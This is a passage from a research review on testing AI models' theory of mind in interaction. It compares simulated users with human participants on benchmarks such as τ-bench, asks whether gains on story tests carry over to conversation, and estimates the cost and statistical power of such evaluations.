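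Evidence on how well newer models ask for information is limited but consistent with the earlier findings. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how agents in a group share information while protecting what is private. People role-playing five of its scenarios scored 0.78 on seeking the information they needed, while the best AI setup, GPT-5 with an added coach for theory of mind, scored 0.32. Only three people played each scenario, and a model judged the conversations.

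### Joint work

Persuasion sets the two parties partly against each other, but in ordinary use a person and an AI mostly work on the same problem. When they do, the person's understanding of the AI matters as much as the AI's understanding of the person. *ChatBench* (2025) turned 396 exam questions into 7,336 conversations in which a person worked out the answer with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict people's accuracy when answering with its help.

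Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied what makes some people better at working with AI than others. They analyzed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. Riedl and Weidmann then fitted a statistical model that separately estimates each problem's difficulty, each person's skill when working alone and their skill when working with AI.

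Skill at working with AI was distinct from skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but no better alone. General intelligence or effort is an unlikely explanation, because either should have helped in both conditions. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking, which stable differences between people, such as education, can't easily explain.

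These results concern the *user's* theory of mind, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as working out what the AI knows and doesn't know and adjusting one's messages to suit. They did not measure whether GPT-4o or Llama inferred anything about the user. Their findings are still relevant to tests of AI because they show that a joint score depends partly on how well the person understands the model. A user who supplies missing context can make a model look attentive even if it has no grasp of its partner. This kind of compensation may partly explain why two models of such unequal ability differed by only six points.

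A gain in performance doesn't show that a person and an AI collaborated, since someone who simply copies GPT-4o's answer will usually improve their score. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that comparing people's performance with and without AI cannot show whether the AI added to their work, replaced it, or combined with it to produce a result neither could have reached alone.

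Researchers can measure mental-state reasoning more directly while people are working together. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) did this with 145 people in 29 human-only teams of five, who solved a problem by chat. They estimated each person's theory of mind from how that person used teammates' messages, and the estimate predicted both individual and team performance. The first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8 percent of the variation in its final result, a modest share but well above what earlier methods had achieved. The same approach could in principle score an AI teammate on how it uses what people tell it. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) examines, with human users, the more practical question of whether improving a model's theory of mind makes it better to talk to.

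## Simulated users in place of people

Human partners can drop out, as many did in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Most interactive tests of AI assistants avoid this problem by using a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the human side. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a conversation costs about 10 cents with a simulated user and over $5 with a person.

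Another advantage of simulated users is that researchers know the right answer to any probe about the user's goals or knowledge, because they write both into its prompt. In MindCraft, researchers had to ask the players for this information.

A simulated user writes the human side of the conversation and may also rate the assistant afterwards, much as GPT-4 scored the role-plays in SOTOPIA. A model may play a user convincingly but be a poor judge of the assistant, or the reverse.

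### The same tasks with 451 people

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the user a private instruction, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

τ-bench does not test theory of mind directly. It has no probes and no score for what the agent worked out about the customer. But the agent has to learn what the customer wants and knows by talking to them, and researchers can replace the user while keeping everything else the same.

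Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this at Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, covered all 165 tasks three times, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one.

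| Share of the user's turns (%) | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The participant said they weren't sure about the order only when the agent later asked about it. GPT-4o gave the same name and ZIP code in full sentences and immediately added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight, partly because the agent had trouble confirming the person's identity.

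In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add bags to another booking.

These habits remove much of what an agent would otherwise have to infer. The participant who didn't give the order number might not have had it, might have missed the question or might have thought it unimportant, and the agent had to find out which. GPT-4o told the agent which. A customer who says "Wrong reservation" shows the agent that it has misunderstood, but the agent still has to work out what the customer had in mind. It doesn't have to when a patient user suggests the next step. A simulated user like this makes the test more like the "revealed" condition of MindGames, where the persuader did not have to ask.

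Nobody has measured how much of the 14-point gap comes from this, and people also lower an agent's score in other ways. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a separate comparison of people and simulators on τ-bench's shopping tasks and examined 45 failed conversations from each. The user was mainly at fault in 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators. If a participant overlooks an item on the instruction sheet, the agent fails the task, and better reasoning about the customer would hardly help because the agent never sees the sheet.

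### The likeness index

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores, each from 0 to 100, into an average they call the User-Sim Index. Four of them compare the behavior of simulators and people: their style, how they spread information over the conversation, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each score averages several measures like those in the table above, and each measure uses the formula

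overlap = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the figure for people. For GPT-4o's polite turns, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical figures would give 100.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the two rates at each level, and subtract the weighted average gap from 100. The sixth score compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent.

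| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of people against another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

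DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked fourth from last, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to its rates with people as the rates with two different groups of people were to each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a reasonable choice for a researcher who only wants a realistic success rate, but a poor one for testing whether an agent can understand a terse customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

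The overlap formula also penalizes small differences more when the behavior is rare. If people do something in 1 percent of turns and the simulator never does it, the overlap is zero, but the difference between 49 and 50 percent lowers it by only one point. The measures also rely on matching words and phrases, and they count a frustrated remark whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

### Simulators and programs as judges

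After each conversation, the participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than the participants did, by 55 percent of the scale for how human the agent seemed and 18 percent for its overall performance. But it gave slightly lower ratings than they did for whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic score did not match people's judgments either. When the program marked an interaction as a failure, participants considered it successful 70.6 percent of the time. They also judged 33 percent of the interactions it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. On these figures, a failing score did not predict that the customer would be dissatisfied.

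The program may still have been right in some of those cases. Customers can be happy with a booking that the agent has changed incorrectly, because they don't know what the database should contain. An agent can also pass the check by correctly refusing a forbidden request, even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. But later audits found faulty tasks and scoring in τ-bench, and a check for one exact final state can reject a good alternative. A test of mental-state reasoning therefore needs to measure how well the agent understands the customer separately from whether it leaves the database in the correct state.

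### Which simulator, and which people

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A gap that large could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents if their developers used different simulators.

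They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the level by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations on the tasks it had never solved with a simulated user, and in only 39.0 percent on those it had solved three times out of five. The researchers conclude that simulators understate an agent's ability on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderate ones.

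The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an agent that solves a task 20 percent of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent would therefore probably have solved some of the "never solved" tasks if the researchers had run the same simulator again. Such chance failures can't easily explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, though three tasks per level is a small sample.

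Differences between groups of people matter more for tests of whether an agent adapts to its partner. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second group had only 22 people. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as changing the correct order to the wrong item. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

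The researchers chose the tasks in a way that fixed the average simulated success rate at 50 percent. So a test with only simulated users would have given almost exactly the right average for the first group, but it would have hidden the agent's trouble with the second group.

### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user on 50 tasks by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

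Most of the drop came from the scores for reactions and success rates. Although the prompt asked for frustration, emotional turns fell from 1.3 percent, the human rate, to 0.7 percent. That alone lowered one measure from 100 to 70. The result suggests that fixing one habit can upset another, but part of the drop reflects how heavily the index weights rare behavior.

Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction, which told the simulator to limit its politeness. Its results moved closer to those of the groups it had matched worst. Asking a simulator for one change may be safer than asking for many. Dou and colleagues similarly found that simulators reproduced a person's way of interacting less fully as the description of that person grew longer.

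Giving a simulator a profile of the user can still make it more realistic. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on a mathematics problem or a document with one of nine AI assistants. They had GPT-4o extract a profile from each conversation, covering traits such as message length, feedback style and what the person already understood. In the tutoring task, real students wrote about 16 words per message. GPT-4o wrote almost 90 when it played the student without a profile and about 24 with the best profiles. The correlation between ratings of the assistants in simulated and real conversations also rose, from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

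A profile of this kind requires a real conversation, so it can't replace people entirely. Besides the person's habits, it may reflect how that conversation went. Someone frustrated by a weak assistant may come across as curt and confused, and the simulator then runs against the same assistant with that description in its prompt. This could account for some of the improved correlation.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a model to play the user instead of prompting one. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it to predict what people wrote next in millions of conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these reports they identified 13 kinds of difficult behavior, and they rewarded the model for producing them at suitable moments.

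The most common of the 13 was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. A test of mental-state reasoning needs something close to this, because the assistant can satisfy such a user only by working out what they want or by asking. Others of the 13 include refusing to answer a clarifying question and adding requirements after the assistant has made progress.

Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded on τ-bench 63.6 percent of the time with people and between 82.4 and 84.4 percent with three leading models as users. With purpose-built simulators, including their own, the agent's success rate stayed within 10.3 points of its rate with people. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 percent with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier user. Zhou and colleagues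 also warn that a purpose-built simulator can make an agent fail by not following the simulator's own instructions. A realistic success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator behaves realistically.

Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with all nine of the other simulators the researchers used for testing. They did not test the agents with people.

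### Users with hidden traits

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a situated test of mental-state reasoning. In 315 scenarios, an assistant sees what a simulated user sees and helps with cooking, housework or phone settings. The user follows its own plan and makes mistakes at set moments, such as skipping a step or plating raw food. The assistant's advice can change what the user does next. The assistant is told how fast the user likes to work and how often the user wants to hear from it, but it has to infer the user's skill and trust in AI.

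The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 53.5 percent of tasks in time across the three settings, ranging from 14.2 percent in the household to 89.3 percent on the phone. The scores don't measure whether an assistant had worked out the user's skill or trust, so poor vision or planning could equally explain the failures. The prompts also tell low-skill users to ask for help often, which makes that trait fairly easy to detect.

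Forty-five people then cooked in the same simulated kitchen, each with three assistants, and ranked them. The benchmark's score for interaction quality agreed with their preferences in 78.5 percent of pairwise comparisons. Simulated users also resembled people in how often they disagreed with advice (a similarity of 0.88 out of 1) and asked for guidance (0.98). But the simulated users spoke to the assistant far more often than people did, with a similarity of only 0.05. Zheng and colleagues suspect this happened because the program kept prompting the simulated user to decide whether to speak. As on τ-bench, an assistant has less to infer from a user's actions when the user talks this much.

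The choice of simulator can also determine what a study finds about users. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied mutual theory of mind, the idea that each party to a conversation forms a view of the other's mind and revises it from the replies. They generated 23,400 conversations with language models on both sides and gave the simulated users traits such as extraversion or little knowledge of AI. They counted how often a user's message treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" This measures what users express, not how well either side infers the other's mental states.

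Such messages made up 17.8 percent of the total with one user model and 52.9 percent with another. Across assistants, the share varied only from 32.2 to 35.4 percent. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the share by 24.0 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. A study that used only one of these two models would have found either a strong effect or almost none.

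Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for studies with people. They are cautious because, in an earlier project that ran the same comparison with simulated and real users, the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real users. Their finding that a flattering assistant barely changed how simulated users treated it may therefore not hold for people.

### Broad simulation and a smaller human check

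The two τ-bench studies show that simulated users can give an inaccurate measure of an agent's performance. Because each study tested people with only one agent, neither can show whether simulators also rank agents incorrectly, which matters more to somebody choosing between agents. The comparisons in SimulatorArena and Interactive Visual Gym suggest that simulators rank agents roughly correctly. But SimulatorArena's assistants ranged from small models to GPT-4o, and large differences in performance are easier to detect than the small ones between leading models.

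Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on the full set of tasks with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. Researchers would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Agreement among several simulators makes a result less dependent on one model, but it can't replace testing with people, since simulators tend to share the same faults.

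For tests of mental-state reasoning, the smaller set should also include tasks in which the agent has to discover something the user knows or wants, because a simulator that volunteers information makes the most difference there. Zhou and colleagues add that researchers should evaluate a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. Otherwise, it could score well by imitating the people it is compared with and still represent other people poorly.

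## Whether gains on story tests carry over to conversation

Training and prompting can raise a model's score on story tests, but developers mostly want models that are better to work with or talk to. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), Nanxu Gong and colleagues examined whether raising these scores also improves interactions with users. They applied four methods of improving story scores to two models, then measured how well the models did in conversations with simulated users and with people.

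The question here is whether raising a model's score on story tests improves its conversation. This is different from whether story scores predict which of several models will converse best. They could do that merely because stronger models tend to be better at both, even if training on stories did nothing for conversation.

### Four ways to raise a story score

Two of the methods change the prompt and two change the model:

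- **Foresee and Reflect** is the prompt from Thinking for Doing that has a model imagine what might happen next before it acts. In the conversational version, the model works out what the user needs, predicts follow-up questions and decides what to add to its answer.
- **Perspective taking** has the model discard everything in the story that the character doesn't know, then answer from what is left. In conversation, the model estimates what the user knows, wants and is missing, and adapts its reply.
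- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on ExploreToM's stories and answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** uses Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

To adapt the training data to first-person dialogue, Gong and colleagues replaced the main character's name with "I". In one item, the model has to say where "I" think Liam will search for a silver letter opener, and the right answer is "hotel lobby". This is still a story question with a two-word answer, in which "I" is a character and there is no user to respond to.

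The conversational versions of the prompts include general advice, such as giving examples and keeping a supportive tone, which could improve replies even if the model inferred nothing about the user. The study has no control prompt containing only that advice.

The base models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. GPT-4o did not receive reinforcement learning because outsiders can train it only in limited ways. The table shows how each method changed the scores. Bold marks statistically significant changes in the three conversation columns.

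| Change from the base model | Story test (points) | ChatBench (points) | Emotional support, MentalChat16K | Emotional support, ESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Foresee and Reflect | +5.3 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Llama, perspective taking | +4.0 | −1.53 | **+0.12** | **+0.08** |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | +4.6 | −1.76 | −0.01 | **−0.06** |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | +20.0 | −0.57 | +0.01 | **−0.06** |
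| GPT-4o, Foresee and Reflect | +1.7 | +0.25 | **+0.21** | **+0.18** |
| GPT-4o, perspective taking | +2.3 | −0.55 | **+0.21** | **+0.06** |
| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | +3.0 | +0.13 | +0.03 | **+0.11** |

The story test is a first-person version of Hi-ToM, on which Llama initially scored 33.5 percent and GPT-4o 49.0 percent. Reinforcement learning used Hi-ToM for training, so its result comes from ToMi instead, where Llama rose from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. With 1,200 Hi-ToM questions, Llama's gains are probably real, but GPT-4o's are small enough to be due to chance.

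### Exam questions and emotional support

In this version of ChatBench, a simulated user works through an exam question with the model, and the score is the share of final answers that are correct. No method changed the overall score significantly. Among the 35 comparisons by subject, the only significant change was a fall in physics for the fine-tuned Llama, from 74.8 to 68.2 percent. The researchers tested each comparison for a rise and for a fall, each at the 5 percent level, so they could expect three or four significant results by chance.

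Scores on document editing and coding did not change significantly either. Each test had only 100 tasks, so it could easily have missed a change of a few points.

The emotional-support tests used 300 cases from each of two collections and rated replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety and ethics. GPT-4o's ratings mostly improved. On MentalChat16K, both prompts raised its overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58, and perspective taking raised its listening rating by 0.49.

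Perspective taking helped Llama a little, but both kinds of training lowered its ethics rating. The rating fell by 0.27 points on MentalChat16K and 0.16 on ESC after fine-tuning, and by 0.35 and 0.40 after reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning also received higher ratings for listening and empathy, so a single score for social skill would have hidden the trade-off.

Larger gains on story tests did not consistently come with larger gains in conversation. Llama gained more than GPT-4o on stories but less in emotional support. The largest story gain, 20 points from reinforcement learning, came with the largest falls in ethics ratings. Much of GPT-4o's improvement may come from the general advice in the prompts rather than any new skill at tracking beliefs. That advice can't explain the smaller gain from fine-tuning on ESC, which involved no such prompt.

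### What a hundred people preferred

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, half for each model family. Each person chose one of six topics, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round, the base model and its variants each wrote a reply, and the person ranked the replies without knowing which model wrote which. The top-ranked reply became part of the conversation.

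To measure agreement between the rankings, the researchers used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone gives the same ranking). If *k* is the number of replies, *R*(*j*) the average rank of reply *j*, and *M* the middle rank, then

*W* = 12 × Σ [*R*(*j*) − *M*]² / (*k*³ − *k*)

When people disagree or have no preference, every reply ends up with an average rank near the middle and *W* is close to zero. *W* was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Fifty people ranking at random would produce an average *W* of 1/50, or 0.02, so participants agreed no more than they would have by ranking at random.

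Across all rounds, GPT-4o's variants had average ranks between 2.43 and 2.56, close to the midpoint of 2.5. The Llama trained by reinforcement learning also had a middling average, but people ranked it first only 11.3 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, which may mean they found its replies acceptable but seldom the best.

The study had enough participants to detect a clear favorite. The researchers calculated that detecting a *W* of 0.10 required 37 people for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama, and they had 50 for each. With four replies, a *W* of 0.10 could mean that one reply had an average rank of 1.9 and each of the others 2.7. The study could have missed a weaker preference, so low power could explain missing a small benefit, but not a large one.

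Individuals can still have clear preferences when *W* is low. In their comments, some participants welcomed sympathy before advice, while others found such replies long or generic and wanted a list of things to do. If people want different things, the best conversational partner is one that works out what each person wants, and an overall ranking can't show how well a variant does this. Someone with a real preference should rank the variants similarly in all three rounds, but the published analysis doesn't report how consistent each person's rankings were.

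The three rounds also didn't test how any one variant handles a whole conversation, because all the variants continued from the same winning reply. If one variant asked a good question and won the round, the other variants could use the answer too. Much of the value may come from asking questions, since one participant complained that the models "just jump into solutions". Moore and colleagues saw much the same behavior in o1-preview and o3.

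### Why the gains may not have carried over

The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's result is that its story scores barely changed, so there was little gain to carry over to conversation. The Llama trained by reinforcement learning did gain 20 points, but this may not have been a gain in theory of mind. Zhong and colleagues found that simple rules can answer most Hi-ToM and ToMi questions, and a model that picks up such rules learns nothing that helps it in conversation. This supports the view that these story tests measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't apply to story tests that such rules can't solve.

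The tasks may also have required little theory of mind. Answering a user's physics question, for example, depends mainly on knowing physics. One way to check is to give the model correct information about the user's mental state and see whether it does better, as Yin and colleagues did in their household simulation. Gong and colleagues did not run this control.

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 390 problems in which a simulated user acts on a mistaken belief. In one, a cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, thinking it is a stock concentrate. InternLM, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste dissolve. GPT-5 explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce. Three models gave better solutions when the researchers supplied the user's actual beliefs and background, and worse ones when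 they supplied another user's.

Knowing the user's mental state therefore helps with these problems, but how much is uncertain because a description of the cook's mistake nearly gives away the solution. The tested model also reads a record of up to ten turns rather than talking to the user.

Ruan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on similar records. When the model had ten turns to read, its solution scores rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points in the four subject areas. The largest gain was in cultural misunderstandings, which were not in the training data, but in that area its scores for identifying the user's beliefs and background fell. The training rewarded good solutions directly, so the model could improve at solving problems without understanding users any better.

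### Training on conversations

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly for conversation, then tested them on stories as well. A program keeps a running record of a simulated user's goals, mood and concerns. A language model uses this record to write the user's messages, and an "oracle" assistant uses it to write the replies. The model in training is given only the conversation and learns to imitate the oracle's replies. The researchers also generated separate questions and answers about the users.

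They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each kind of material alone and on both together. The story score below averages results on ToMi and two BigToM tasks. The reply score, from the PrefEval benchmark, measures whether the model's replies respect preferences a user conveyed earlier in the conversation.

| Training material | Story score (%) | Reply score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Questions and answers only | 52.3 | 22.7 |
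| Conversations only | 46.3 | 66.0 |
| Both | 57.1 | 65.4 |

Training on questions and answers raised the story score by 11.8 points and slightly lowered the reply score. This is clearer evidence than the GPT-4o results that a story score can rise without better replies, because the story gain was large and the reply score had plenty of room to improve. Training on conversations raised both scores, but mainly the reply score. Training seems to help most with the kind of output the model is trained to produce.

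Training OLMo-3-7B on both materials raised its reply score by 26.6 points but lowered its scores on BigToM's belief and action questions by 8.2 and 7.0 points. Llama and a Qwen model improved on both BigToM tasks.

These results are limited evidence about conversation. Respecting a preference may require only remembering it, and Wang and colleagues did not test the models in live conversations with people. The amount of training data also differed between the conditions in the table. Showing that the hidden mental states caused the gains would require comparing these models with others trained on replies from an assistant that couldn't see the record. The study is recent, but its models are small, and one of them is the same Llama that Gong's team used.

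### What a decisive study would correlate

Models with higher mental-state scores also tend to perform better. In *LLM-Hanabi*, the card-game benchmark, game scores across 14 models had a correlation of 0.76 with first-order theory-of-mind scores and 0.58 with second-order scores. *LLM-Hanabi* concludes that interpreting a partner's hint matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own. With 14 models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.92, which easily includes the second.

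Ruan and colleagues' published scores for identifying beliefs and solving problems correlate even more strongly, at 0.94 across 11 models on the ten-turn problems about user preferences. But neither study compares story tests with conversation. In each, both scores come from the same games or records, and a language model judged the mental-state answers. Neither study controls for general ability, and a model that reasons better overall will probably do better on both measures.

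A decisive study would measure the correlation between models' scores on a story test and their success in live conversations with people, controlling for general ability. The story test would need to have passed an audit for shortcuts and to include matching stories in which the character's belief is true. The conversations would involve tasks that a model can complete only by finding out what its partner knows or wants. A full-information baseline on the same tasks would be a good control.

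Recording which beliefs mattered in each conversation would also help. In Yin and colleagues' household tasks, the smallest Qwen model made 145 correct choices about where an agent should fetch an object, and it had some other belief wrong every time. A score averaged over all beliefs can therefore obscure the connection between understanding and action.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent power takes about 30 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Because versions of the same model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

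To find out whether raising a model's score on story tests causes it to converse better, researchers would need to train two copies of each of several current models, one on stories that require theory of mind and one on similar stories that don't. They could then check whether the models that improved most on new story tests also improved most in conversation with people.

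## What situated tests cost to build, run and repeat

Testing 30 models in 100 conversations each with people would take 1,000 hours of participants' time and $15,000 in pay, if each conversation lasted 20 minutes and participants earned $15 an hour. With simulated users, the same number of conversations would cost $300, at the 10 cents per conversation that Dou and colleagues estimated. Either way, researchers would also have to build and check the tasks and run enough episodes to tell the models apart.

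### Building the tasks

EnactToM reports its costs in unusual detail. A language model writes its household tasks, and Juneja and colleagues put the cost of one attempt at about $0.52. Most attempts fail a check, so each task in the final benchmark cost about $9.70, or roughly $2,900 for all 300. That implies about 19 attempts per task, which would take about four hours if run one after another at the reported average of 13 minutes each. The paper's estimate is one to two hours.

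These figures leave out the researchers' time. They rated 50 tasks by hand to set the pass marks for the two AI judges, checked the depth labels on 50 tasks and read 40 failed episodes. They used two judges because each missed a different kind of flaw. GPT-5.2 rarely flagged tasks in which an agent's private instructions gave away the plan, and Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task. Without the judges, 50 to 90 percent of tasks failed later quality checks. The team also used existing 3D houses, which a group without them would have to build.

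Simple games take less work to produce. For MindGames, the persuasion game, Moore and colleagues listed the conditions that every game had to meet, and a program searched for combinations that met them. It produced 10,000 games, each of which the persuader could win. If each proposal had affected only two things, only 56 games would have been possible. The researchers chose three, which allowed tens of thousands of games but made the game harder to play because players had much more to track.

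### Running an episode

A story question normally takes one model call. EnactToM allows an average of 19 turns per episode, and its teams average 2.7 agents, so an episode can take about 53 calls if every agent acts on every turn.

The prompts also grow, because the model usually has to reread what has happened so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text, an agent reads 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 turns' worth of text in one episode, ten times as much as if it read each turn once. Long logs can also make a run impossible. In Ma and colleagues' 2023 grid-world pilot, some prompts were too long for the model.

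Running the tests still costs little. One run of one EnactToM task with GPT-5.4 cost about $0.256, or half a cent per call, and took 16 minutes on average. The reported cost for Gemini-Flash is $0.002, or 0.004 cents per call, which looks too low for prompts of this length.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose one agent succeeds 40 percent of the time and another 50 percent. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5 percent level. The number of independent episodes each agent needs is approximately

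*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a reasonable target. Telling 45 percent from 50 percent would take about 1,560 episodes per agent.

Repeated runs of the same task count for less, because an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again. EnactToM's results show how much this matters. Gemini-Flash's pass rates on the standard split imply that, out of 40 tasks, it solved 9 in all three runs, 5 in two, 14 in one and 12 in none. The correlation between runs of the same task is therefore about 0.36. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent episodes that the runs are worth is

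total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*] = 120 / (1 + 2 × 0.36) ≈ 70

However many times the researchers repeated those 40 tasks, the results would never provide more information than about 111 independent episodes (40 / 0.36). Each repeat counts as a full independent episode only if the claim is limited to those 40 tasks.

Giving both agents the same tasks helps, since a hard task lowers both their scores. If two agents' results were as closely correlated as Gemini-Flash's repeated runs, about 250 shared tasks would be enough. EnactToM has 300, so a single run of each would suffice.

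The table compares three kinds of test for one agent. It uses GPT-5.4's average price per call in EnactToM for the story test as well, and assumes that conversations with people have eight messages from the agent and last 20 minutes.

| | 1,000-item story test | 390 household episodes | 390 conversations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1,000 | about 20,700 | about 3,100 |
| Time | a few seconds or minutes per item | 104 hours of simulation | 130 hours of participants' time |
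| Main cost | $5 for the model | $100 for the model | $1,950 in pay |
| Smallest gap it can reliably detect | 6 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The household test needs about 20 times as many calls as the story test and gives a less precise result. Still, running it costs only $100, far less than building enough different tasks, which would cost about $3,800 for 390 tasks at $9.70 each. The story test's advantage is smaller than it looks if several of its questions concern the same story, because those answers aren't independent.

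When a study's tests differ in size, the smaller one can miss a gain that the larger one detects. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* used two story tests, with 1,200 and 5,994 questions, and a coding test with 100 tasks. It compared coding scores as if each model had done a separate set of tasks. With success rates near 50 percent, such a comparison can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more, while 5,994 independent questions could be enough to detect a gap of 2.5 points. A training method could therefore produce the same modest gain on the larger story test and the coding test, yet appear to help only with stories.

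### Participants' time

In the 2025 MindGames study, Moore and colleagues paid participants the equivalent of $15 an hour plus $1 for each successful persuasion. Participants played 3.2 games on average and won about a quarter of them, so the bonus averaged $0.82 per person.

The 20-minute session length used above is an assumption, because published studies seldom report the average. It matches Dou and colleagues' estimate of over $5 per conversation, since $5 pays for 20 minutes at $15 an hour. MindCraft games averaged about seven minutes, and at that length 390 conversations would take 46 hours instead of 130.

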